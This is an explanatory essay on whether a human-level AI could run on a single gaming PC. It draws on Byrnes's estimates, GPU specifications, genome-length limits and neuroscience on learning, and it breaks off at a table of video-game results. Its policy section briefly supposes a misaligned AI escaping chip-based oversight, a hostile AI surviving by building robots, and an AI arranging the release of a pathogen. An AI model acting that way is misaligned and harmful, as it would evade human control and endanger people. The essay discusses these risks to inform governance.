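# Could a human-level AI run on a home computer?

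## What is being claimed, and why does it matter?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work of a capable person. The leading AI companies pursue it by training models in data centres that hold many thousands of specialised chips, and they answer users' requests from data centres too. Some researchers think that present methods need this scale but intelligence itself needs far less. They think a better way of learning, once found, could run on a single gaming PC.

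Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave numerical estimates for this view in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI at or above the human level. Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which he estimates does no more useful arithmetic per second than a good graphics card. A graphics card, or GPU, does many small calculations at once. Games use it to draw images, and AI programs use it to multiply large tables of numbers.

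### Five quantities

A learning algorithm is the program that turns data or experience into knowledge and skill. Its length is the amount of code a programmer would have to write. The program produces a trained model, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the model's size determines how much memory a computer needs to hold it. Running compute is the computation per second needed to use the trained model, and training compute is the total computation used to produce it. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and running compute in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The last quantity is the amount of data or experience the algorithm learns from.

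Any one of these can be small while another is enormous. Take a large language model (LLM), which developers train first to predict text and then usually train further by reward. A few hundred lines of code can describe the network and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. One of those lines sets the width of the network's layers, and changing that width from 100 to 10,000 adds two characters to the program but multiplies the computation for each word by roughly ten thousand. OpenAI's GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Byrnes calculates that they fill 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and a commenter under his post estimated that training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The fastest gaming card of 2026 would need about 45 years to do that much arithmetic at its top rated speed, and it could not hold the model in its memory.

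Developers can also trade these quantities against each other. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, lowers the running compute of the final product, but the large model has to be trained first. A learner with a good prior (sound assumptions about the world before seeing the data) is more data-efficient, meaning it can reach a given level of skill from fewer examples. Researchers describe some of these tradeoffs with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance also falls over time, a trend called algorithmic progress.

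### Byrnes's probabilities and their conditions

Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 card, is enough to run human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be able to run it at 20% of human speed or faster. At 20% of human speed, the machine would take five days to do work that takes a person one day.

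He uses "human-level" to mean an AI that can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computer design. His estimate applies about three years after people widely know how to build such an AI, which allows time for improvement. He would shorten that period if the AIs helped with the work and lengthen it if only a few people knew how to build them. For the 2033 machine, he assumes that the chip industry carries on as usual. Both probabilities are for running the AI, not training it, although he suspects that training would fit on one card too.

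The claim is hard to test because it allows a three-year grace period. Byrnes could still be right if the first AI at von Neumann's level filled a data centre, and until such an AI exists the evidence has to be indirect. He calls all his numbers Fermi estimates, meaning rough calculations intended to get the right power of ten. In June 2024 he corrected two parts of his argument about memory but did not change his headline probabilities.

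Other forecasts are far higher or far lower. When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running an AI at human parity, five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 times the figure he used for an RTX 4090. The gap may be partly due to definitions, since the Metaculus question set a much lower bar than he did. Byrnes thought an oversized language model might meet that lower bar by brute force, using a huge amount of compute, whereas an AI like von Neumann would require new ideas that might also reduce the compute needed to run it.

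At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has said he would not be surprised if people eventually ran human-level AI on a home computer from 1995. He thought a superintelligence could probably get such an AI to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim and doubted the second, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. He did not pursue it, since an AI that fits on a 4090 already has the same policy consequences.

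He also described how he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thought this would most likely happen if AI researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, make up for it with scale, and still do not find the principle within those few years.

### The cards and the data centre

The RTX 4090 has had one successor, the RTX 5090, which Nvidia describes on its *GeForce RTX 5090* product page as the most powerful GeForce ever made. No newer card had replaced it by September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported a leaker's claim about the next series in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*. The technical figures below come from Nvidia's specifications, and the launch prices come from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils GeForce RTX 50 Blackwell*.

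| Card | 32-bit arithmetic, FLOP/s | 16-bit matrix arithmetic, FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 |

These are peak rates, and real programs fall short of them. Byrnes used the 32-bit figure for the 4090. AI programs mostly multiply matrices of less precise numbers, which the cards process faster. The 5090, for example, reaches 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can read from its memory. It matters because a chip may spend most of its time waiting for a model's parameters to arrive from memory. The 4090 can read its whole memory about 42 times a second and the 5090 about 56 times.

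One generation of graphics cards brought 27% faster arithmetic, a third more memory and 78% more memory bandwidth. If the next series slips to 2028, the PC of 2033 may be only a few such generations ahead of today's, and most of the increase from Byrnes's first probability to his second would have to come from the slower speed he allows.

Such a machine has become more expensive to buy for the home. The RTX 5090 cost about $9,400 in the United States in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026), which blames a shortage of memory chips. TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo, ma costa ancora il 236% in più* (2026) reported that the price fell in November but was still 236% above list. The price doesn't change what the card can compute, but it affects how many people own one, and Byrnes's worry about hardware in everybody's hands depends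 partly on that. He cited sales of 130,000 RTX 4090s in the card's first months, apparently mostly to individuals.

Nobody will train a frontier model on a home computer by present methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model whose training passed 10²⁵ FLOP. An RTX 5090 running at its peak 16-bit rate would need about 1,500 years to do that much computation. Training today's frontier models takes at least as much, and probably far more. By 2023, the largest training runs had been doubling in size about every six months since 2010, and another three and a half years at that pace would bring them past 10²⁷ FLOP. The claim about home computers therefore needs either a different way of learning or a model that somebody else has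 already trained.

### What rules on chips could not reach

Governments can oversee AI through chips because frontier training is easy to notice. It takes thousands of expensive processors in one place, enough electricity to run them, and a company that can afford both. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to test large models for dangerous abilities, monitor large deployments, and step in quickly when a model causes harm. Someone running a human-level AI on a gaming PC would escape all of these measures.

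The first reason Byrnes gives for caring about the question is that the hardware a human-level AI needs affects how easily it could be controlled. Some people hope that regulation, monitoring and enlightened self-interest will keep anyone from ever building a misaligned human-level AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. That hope looks more plausible if the program needs a giant cluster than if it runs on a 2023 gaming PC. If a gaming PC is enough, he writes, the technology would be "abundant and ungovernable", short of extraordinary measures such as totalitarian-level surveillance.

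The amount of computation needed for training matters more for policy than Byrnes allows. If training still needed a data centre, only a few companies could produce the model, which would seem to give regulators some control. Byrnes doubts that this control would last. He expects the parameters of a trained model to end up on the dark web sooner or later, and anyone who had them could fine-tune the model (train it a little further for a new purpose) with far less computation than the original training took. Pilz and colleagues also treat the release of parameters as irreversible and warn that competitors or states may steal them. But governments can demand better security from a few companies to prevent leaks. They could not regulate training this way if the whole process fit on one graphics card.

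The consequences also depend on how much hardware is needed. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and computation, thought that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. At the 4090's launch price, those would cost $1.6 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but easily affordable for a medium-sized company. A rule aimed at the largest clusters would not cover this system either.

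Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developing AGI sooner would leave less of a "compute overhang", the stock of existing chips on which a new algorithm could run immediately. Byrnes argues that if a 2023 gaming PC is enough, the overhang already exists and hurrying would do little to prevent it. The size of the computer also affects whether a hostile AI could survive without people to run its power stations and chip factories. Byrnes can imagine one chip and one remotely operated robot building more robots from salvaged parts, but he grants that this wouldn't work if each robot needed 10,000 GPUs. Some people also dismiss human-level AI because they expect it to need impossible amounts of electricity and hardware. Byrnes replies that in 2023 anyone could rent eight data-centre GPUs for under $10 an hour, so even if he were wrong by a factor of ten, an AI as capable as von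 Neumann would cost less than many human workers.

### Would larger computers stay ahead?

If a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data centre can presumably run a far better one, or a great many copies. One could conclude that small machines hardly matter as long as responsible organisations own the big ones. Pilz and colleagues make this argument most carefully, though they wrote about the falling cost of training in general.

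In the paper's model, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = H(*i*), where H is the price performance of hardware. That budget yields a performance *p* = A(*b*), where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so *p* = A(H(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed investment buys more performance each year. Since the largest investors benefit from the same improvements as everyone else, they reach each new ability first and have usually moved on to better ones by the time a hobbyist reaches it. In practice they have also raised their spending faster than others and kept their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The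 paper concludes that oversight of the largest users of computation can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time.

Byrnes accepts that bigger systems will be smarter, but he argues that some dangers depend on an AI's absolute ability. An AI that can do innovative science at von Neumann's level could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new pandemic pathogen, however clever the AIs in data centres are. The stronger systems help only if their owners use them to make the world resistant to such attacks, and he doubts that they will. He compares this to gain-of-function research, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, which clever people and powerful institutions have not managed to ban.

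The two sides disagree less on this point than they first appear to. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to spread, and they say the attacker may have the advantage in biotechnology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. They also describe performance ceilings, levels beyond which more computation adds little of use, where smaller actors catch up with the leaders. The two sides still disagree about how many dangers are ones where a lead in computation gives defenders little protection. In cybersecurity, defenders with better AI could find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker systems exploited them, so such a lead may help much more there than against a pathogen.

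Another reason for calm is that the first human-level AI might be so inefficient that it barely ran on the world's largest cluster, in which case people would have its help in preparing for more efficient versions. Byrnes answers that far more experiments take place on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group might find the decisive algorithm first. Even if a large company found it first, the time to prepare could be short. Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to build defences after a dangerous ability is discovered and before it spreads. Under Byrnes's conditions, a version for the gaming PC would arrive about three years after the method became widely known.

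## How short could the learning program be?

The idea that a short program could grow into a human mind is almost as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could hold a typed conversation so well that a questioner could not reliably tell it from a person. He called this test the imitation game, and it was his bar for human-level ability. He thought the main difficulty would be programming. He worried less about hardware, because the parts of a 1950 machine that resembled nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

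Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, or bits. Turing favoured the low end and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), at least against a blind opponent. By his count, the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held twice that. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write roughly 10⁹ digits, so he thought a faster method was desirable.

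Turing's alternative was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He gave no figure for the length of the child program, but he matched the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Biologists have since sequenced the hereditary material, and its length gives a limit on the program's length that Turing could not have calculated.

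### An upper limit from the genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A person inherits one copy from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information. The brain grows from the genome, so its inherited design, including whatever learning algorithm it uses, should fit in 775 megabytes. The memory of one RTX 5090 could hold about forty copies of a file that size.

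The true figure is presumably much lower, because the same DNA also describes the liver, the bones and the immune system. How much lower is hard to say, because the brain's share of the genome can't be measured separately. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the number of protein-coding genes at roughly 20,000, and many of these are used both in the brain and elsewhere. The length of a genome is also only loosely related to how much information it holds. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a person, according to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019).

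A comparison with chimpanzees gives a rough idea of how much of the design is specific to humans. Where the two genomes line up, they differ at a little over 1% of positions. About half of those changes, perhaps 18 million, happened on the human side after the two lines split, and a compact file listing each change and its position would take about 23 megabytes. Longer insertions, deletions and duplications would add to the file, but most of the changes in it probably have no effect on the brain. Zador finds no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle compared with a mouse brain, and he suspects that the gap between mouse and human is smaller than the gap between current AI and the mouse. If he is right, a program as capable as an animal might need only modest changes to reach human ability, but someone would still have to write the part of the design that people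 share with animals.

### Rules for wiring a brain

An adult brain contains far more detail than 775 megabytes could hold. The roundworm *C. elegans* is small enough that a full list of its neural connections would fit in its genome. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), and individuals of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a complete table of which neuron connects to which would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

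Zador makes the same calculation for the human brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand synapses each. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even without recording the strength of each connection. Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for growing connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. Another of his examples, a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, is just as short but takes an enormous amount of computation to follow.

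He also thinks that most animal behaviour is innate, which conflicts with Turing's picture of blank sheets. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. On this view, the genome encodes innate behaviour as well as a learning algorithm, and its 775 megabytes limit the size of the two combined.

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small genome can encode real skill by building two artificial neural networks. The larger "p-network" does the task. The much smaller "g-network" represents the genome and generates the p-network's parameters. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair fills in the whole p-network.

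Training alternates between the two. The researchers train the p-network on the task for a short time, train the g-network to reproduce the resulting parameters, replace the p-network's parameters with that reproduction, and start again. They went round this loop 500 times in the handwriting experiment. Their goal was to minimise

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*)

where *E*₀(*G*) is the p-network's error before it has any training of its own, *H*(*G*) is the amount of information in the g-network *G*, and *γ* sets the tradeoff between the two. In practice they chose a size for the g-network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

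| Task | Compression | Performance straight from the g-network | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322 times | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038 times | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92 times | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500 times | close to the trained score | about double the untrained score |
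| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9 times | close to the trained score | runs, often by odd methods such as sliding |

Guessing at random would score 10% on either image task. In the first row, a g-network with 1,973 parameters rebuilt a p-network with 636,010 parameters. Shuffling the rebuilt parameters reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the g-network had captured the arrangement of the connections as well as their general range of strengths.

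The results on learning are weaker. On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level than networks with random parameters but improved no faster. Starting from a g-network trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. But a g-network trained on the photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying the entire trained network did, with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on. The simulated cheetah grown from a g-network ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. These experiments support Zador's claim that a compact genome can carry finished skills, but they give less support to the idea that it can carry a better learning algorithm, which the home-computer claim needs.

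*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, and finds far more compressed solutions that perform equally well. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the method in which the genome holds a range of likely strengths for each connection and the network draws its parameters from that range.

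The compression in all this work shortens the description of a network but doesn't reduce the computation needed to run it. The g-network for handwriting has to fill in all 636,010 parameters of the p-network, which then does the same arithmetic as any other network of its size.

### How many lines of code?

John Carmack, who co-created *Doom* and now runs the AI company Keen Technologies, has used the genome argument to estimate the program's length. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2022, he said that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. He bet that researchers were missing fewer than six key insights, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. His standard for AGI is a "universal remote worker" that can do anything a person does through a computer.

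He gave his reasons in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023). A person's whole DNA comes to less than a gigabyte. He put the brain's part at about 40 megabytes, without giving a source, and said it was not tightly coded. For comparison, he said the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines of code.

The genome holds far more data than the tens of thousands of lines of code Carmack estimates. If a line of code averages 40 bytes, the genome's 775 megabytes correspond to about 19 million lines, nearly as many as Chrome has. His figure of 40 megabytes would be a million lines, and a program of 30,000 lines would fill only 1.2 megabytes. His estimate therefore requires the brain's share of the genome to be small and most of that share to be redundant. Both are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

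His better evidence is that existing AI programs are short. He said that the core code of systems such as GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold is thousands of lines long. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has published two small programs that anyone can check. The first, nanoGPT, defines a language model in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more. With eight data-centre GPUs, it reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about four days. Karpathy's later program, nanochat, adds the remaining parts of a simple chatbot, including a web page for talking to it. Willison (2025) counts about 8,000 lines in nanochat. On eight rented GPUs, four hours of training costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a basic conversation. Twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2.

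Commercial systems need more code than this, to prepare data and coordinate thousands of chips. Karpathy's programs also rely on PyTorch, a large library that handles the arithmetic, and Carmack acknowledges that today's short programs depend on big frameworks. These programs also need a lot of human writing to learn from. But enlarging a network adds almost nothing to its code. If an LLM like today's ever met Carmack's bar, he could be right about the length of the program even if the hardware filled a data centre.

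Carmack's project has not yet tested his estimate. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk in which he described a robot that learns to play a real Atari console using a camera and a mechanical joystick.

### Short learners that no computer could run

Mathematicians have already defined general learners that are far shorter than anything Carmack has in mind. Ray Solomonoff described one in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence of data will continue by considering every possible program that would produce the data so far. A program *p* that is *l*(*p*) bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, so each extra bit halves its influence. The total weight behind a sequence *x* is

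*M*(*x*) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

where the sum covers all programs whose output begins with *x*. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the total weights of the possible continuations. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions and rewards. It uses the same kind of weighting to predict what would follow from each action and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Dreams of AIXI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this a relatively simple brute-force algorithm for a computer with infinite or nearly infinite power.

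No real computer can run either method exactly, because some programs never finish and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. A modified version of AIXI avoids this problem by limiting the length of the programs and the number of steps each one can run, but it still has to try every program within the length limit. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. An RTX 5090 would need about 400 million years to try them all, even if it could test a whole program with each arithmetic operation.

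Leonid Levin published a more efficient search in 1973, for problems whose answers are easy to check. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time proportional to 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is its length in bits. If a program of length *l* can find and check the answer in *t* steps, Levin search finds an answer in at most about 2ˡ × *t* steps. It is therefore as fast as the best possible program, apart from the factor 2ˡ, which does not depend on the size of the problem. For a one-kilobyte program, that factor has about 2,400 digits. A few lines of mathematics can therefore define a learner that would take longer than the age of the universe to solve a toy problem, so limiting a program's length does not limit its running time.

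### The cell and the search behind the genome

One objection to the 775-megabyte limit is that DNA does nothing by itself. It is read and acted on by machinery already in the fertilised egg, including membranes, molecules from the mother, and ribosomes, which build proteins. Genes describe most of the parts of this machinery, but every cell comes from an earlier cell, never from a genome alone. Chemistry also supplies some of the structure, since a gene lists the building blocks of a protein and the chain then folds largely by itself. *The Genomic Code* (2024) treats the genome as a compressed model of the organism, which evolution encoded over many generations and which each individual decodes as it grows. The 775 megabytes leave out part of the decoder this requires.

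The decoder probably adds little that is specific to intelligence. Yeast cells and mice read their genes with much the same machinery as people do, though neither has human-level intelligence. Karpathy's 600 lines depend on PyTorch and the design of the chip much as the genome depends on its decoder. A programmer would also need to copy only the learning algorithm, not the chemistry that builds it. But some instructions may take only a few letters of DNA because chemistry does the rest, and these might take many lines of code. The genome therefore gives a good estimate of the program's length but doesn't strictly prove it.

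A short program can also be very hard to find. Zador says evolution selected the wiring rules over hundreds of millions of years, from quadrillions of individuals. Blind search could not find even Carmack's program, because the number of possible 1.2-megabyte files has nearly three million digits. Evolution succeeded by keeping small improvements. Turing expected experimenters to be faster than evolution, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of the right change instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

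Zador describes two nested loops in animals: evolution is the outer loop, and learning within a lifetime is the inner one. He argues that training an artificial network has to accomplish what both loops do. If so, developers who start from a simple program must either supply what evolution discovered, through insight or neuroscience, or use data and computation to search for some of it. The genome limits how much they would have to supply because, apart from what the cell adds, everything evolution passed on to a newborn brain had to fit in the same 775 megabytes.

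The program for a human-level learner is probably no longer than the code of a large web browser, and it may be far shorter. But it could still need hardware of almost any size. One more round of division among the cells that produce neurons can double the number of neurons with almost no extra DNA. In the scheme of Shuvaev and colleagues, the smallest workable genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A 775-megabyte genome could describe a brain that does 10¹³ operations a second or one that does 10¹⁸, and an RTX 5090 could match only the first.

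## How much of human ability is learned, and how much is built in?

If people learn an ability after birth, a short program could learn it too, given similar experience. If evolution built it in, a program that copies only the brain's learning algorithm will lack it. Developers would then have to write the ability into the program, train the program on records of people using it, or run a search that finds it again. The instructions for built-in abilities fit in the genome, but rediscovering them could take far more work than one person or one computer could do.

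*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Jacob Cannell, 2015) compares two views of how much of the mind is built in. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind consists of many specialised programs, which natural selection shaped for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. Cannell prefers the view that the genome supplies a learning system, a source of reward, a rough wiring plan and a few simple circuits, and that people learn everything else.

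### One algorithm across the cortex

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, handles vision, hearing, language and planning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that its regions look alike under the microscope and proposed that they all carry out the same basic operation. On this view, an area becomes visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and the genome or a programmer would need to describe the design only once. The main human visual area has 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think that its initial design is more complex than that of any other region.

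In *A lightly-edited email conversation* (2016), the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone distinguished three ways in which brain areas could be uniform: they could share a computation, a learning rule or a way of communicating with each other. He found a shared computation the least plausible and a shared way of communicating the most plausible. A compact learning program mainly requires a shared learning rule, since a programmer can give different areas different wiring with little extra code.

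The best-known experiments on this question used ferrets. In newborn animals, surgeons damaged a midbrain area that normally receives signals from the eyes, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which passes them to the auditory cortex. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The auditory cortex received visual signals for the rest of the animal's life.

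The auditory cortex changed its organisation as a result. It normally holds a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, but Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of visual space there instead (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found clusters of cells that respond to edges at a particular angle, as in normal visual cortex, though the layout was less orderly (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, 2000).

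Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, then tested ferrets with only one half of the brain rewired. The ferrets learned to go one way when they heard a sound and the other way when the normal half of the brain saw a light (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). The researchers then showed a light to the rewired half. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they would have gone to the sound side, but they went to the light side. They could still do this after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, but not after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

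Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that this need not mean the auditory cortex took on a new function. The ferrets only had to detect a light, and a general ability to detect signals would be enough for that. The original researchers also suggested that the auditory and visual areas might process their inputs in similar ways to begin with. This weakens the claim that cortex can turn into something new, but it fits Mountcastle's proposal quite well, because he predicted that the two areas would already do much the same thing. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether the same tissue could learn language or planning.

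The rewired auditory thalamus kept its normal arrangement of cells despite the change in input, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that rewiring altered the connections between the two halves of the cortex but not the paths from thalamus to cortex. Some of the large-scale wiring plan therefore seems to be innate.

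### Byrnes's learner and its drives

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that the signals these parts send out at first help the animal no more often than random signals would. These parts include the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about another 10%. Byrnes accepts that their learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning speed are innate. An untrained artificial neural network starts in the same condition, since its programmer has chosen its design but its parameters are still random.

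The remaining tenth, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem in his next essay, *Two subsystems*. It runs reflexes and sends rewards and other teaching signals to the parts that learn. A mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects an approaching bird, connected directly to another that makes the mouse run. Byrnes says squirrels and people have broadly similar learning systems, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a person's rewards social status.

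He points out that the cortex has three layers in some places and six in others, with smooth gradations between them, as one would expect if a single algorithm ran with different settings. He also cites the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion tiny granule cells whose local connections look random. Cells that receive random mixtures of signals can do nothing useful with them until they learn which mixtures matter. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* adds a 2023 study of mice by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Most of the brain's detailed built-in design may be in those regions.

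This evidence is suggestive at best. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of finding that the hypothesis explains other facts about the brain, which is hard for anyone else to check. Studies of newborns could test it more directly, but it is difficult to show that a baby has a skill, did not learn it, and produces it with the cortex. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue.

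Byrnes's plan would require a programmer to write a steering system as well as a learner. The steering system could be much simpler than the human one, because an AI doesn't need hunger or a fear of spiders to do science. Byrnes thinks the AI probably needs curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a drive to attend to people, language and technology. Without something to direct its curiosity, a learner might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds.

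### Learning without human examples

AI researchers have a similar argument about their programs. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, and that simpler methods which make better use of growing computing power keep outperforming them. Asterisk reports that many AI researchers had accepted this by about 2020. The lesson suggests that a human-level AI could be a short program, but it gives less reason to expect that a small computer could run it, because Sutton's simple methods did better by using more computation.

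David Silver and Sutton took the argument further in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expect AI systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, because relying on human data limits how capable they can become. Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

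In those three days it played 4.9 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, so at roughly 200 moves a game it examined more than a trillion positions. Based on the size of its network, this took roughly 2 to 3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 about four years at its top rated speed. The finished program could play on one machine with four of Google's AI chips. AlphaGo Zero's program was short and could run on modest hardware, but its training was far beyond a home computer, and Go is much simpler than the world people live in.

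The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" (2018) that programs of this kind are not blank slates. DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and a type of network suited to patterns on a grid. They also built in the fact that rotating the board makes no important difference. Marcus thinks a general AI would need innate machinery too, including ways to represent objects, places, causes, and individuals that persist over time. His list is short, however, and such machinery might take only a modest amount of code. He and Sutton disagree more about what the program should contain than about how long it has to be.

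### What infants seem to know

Marcus's list resembles what developmental psychologists have found in babies. Elizabeth Spelke argues that human thought rests on a few systems of core knowledge, which represent objects, agents and their goals, number, and space. Infants as young as two months expect an object to hold together and move as a single bounded whole. If evolution supplies such expectations, a baby has much less to learn.

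Even a two-month-old has had time to learn something. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds of experience. He accepts that some knowledge is innate, but he expects to find it in the brainstem rather than the cortex.

The cortex is also not entirely uniform. One widely used map divides it into 180 areas, which differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their cells and their connections. Cannell concedes that the same areas appear in the same places from person to person, and that this seems to favour the modular view. Byrnes compares the differences between areas to the settings and wiring of an artificial network. He says that engineers could copy them from the neuroscience literature, and that some must be unnecessary, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

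### A video game without the familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much adults rely on what they already know. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. Players were not told the goal. The researchers then changed the game's appearance to hide one kind of cue at a time, while keeping the layout, the rewards and the shortest route the same. In one further version they changed how ladders worked, and in another they turned the whole game on its side. A different group of 120 people played each version.

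| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background texture hides where one can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 | 7,031 |
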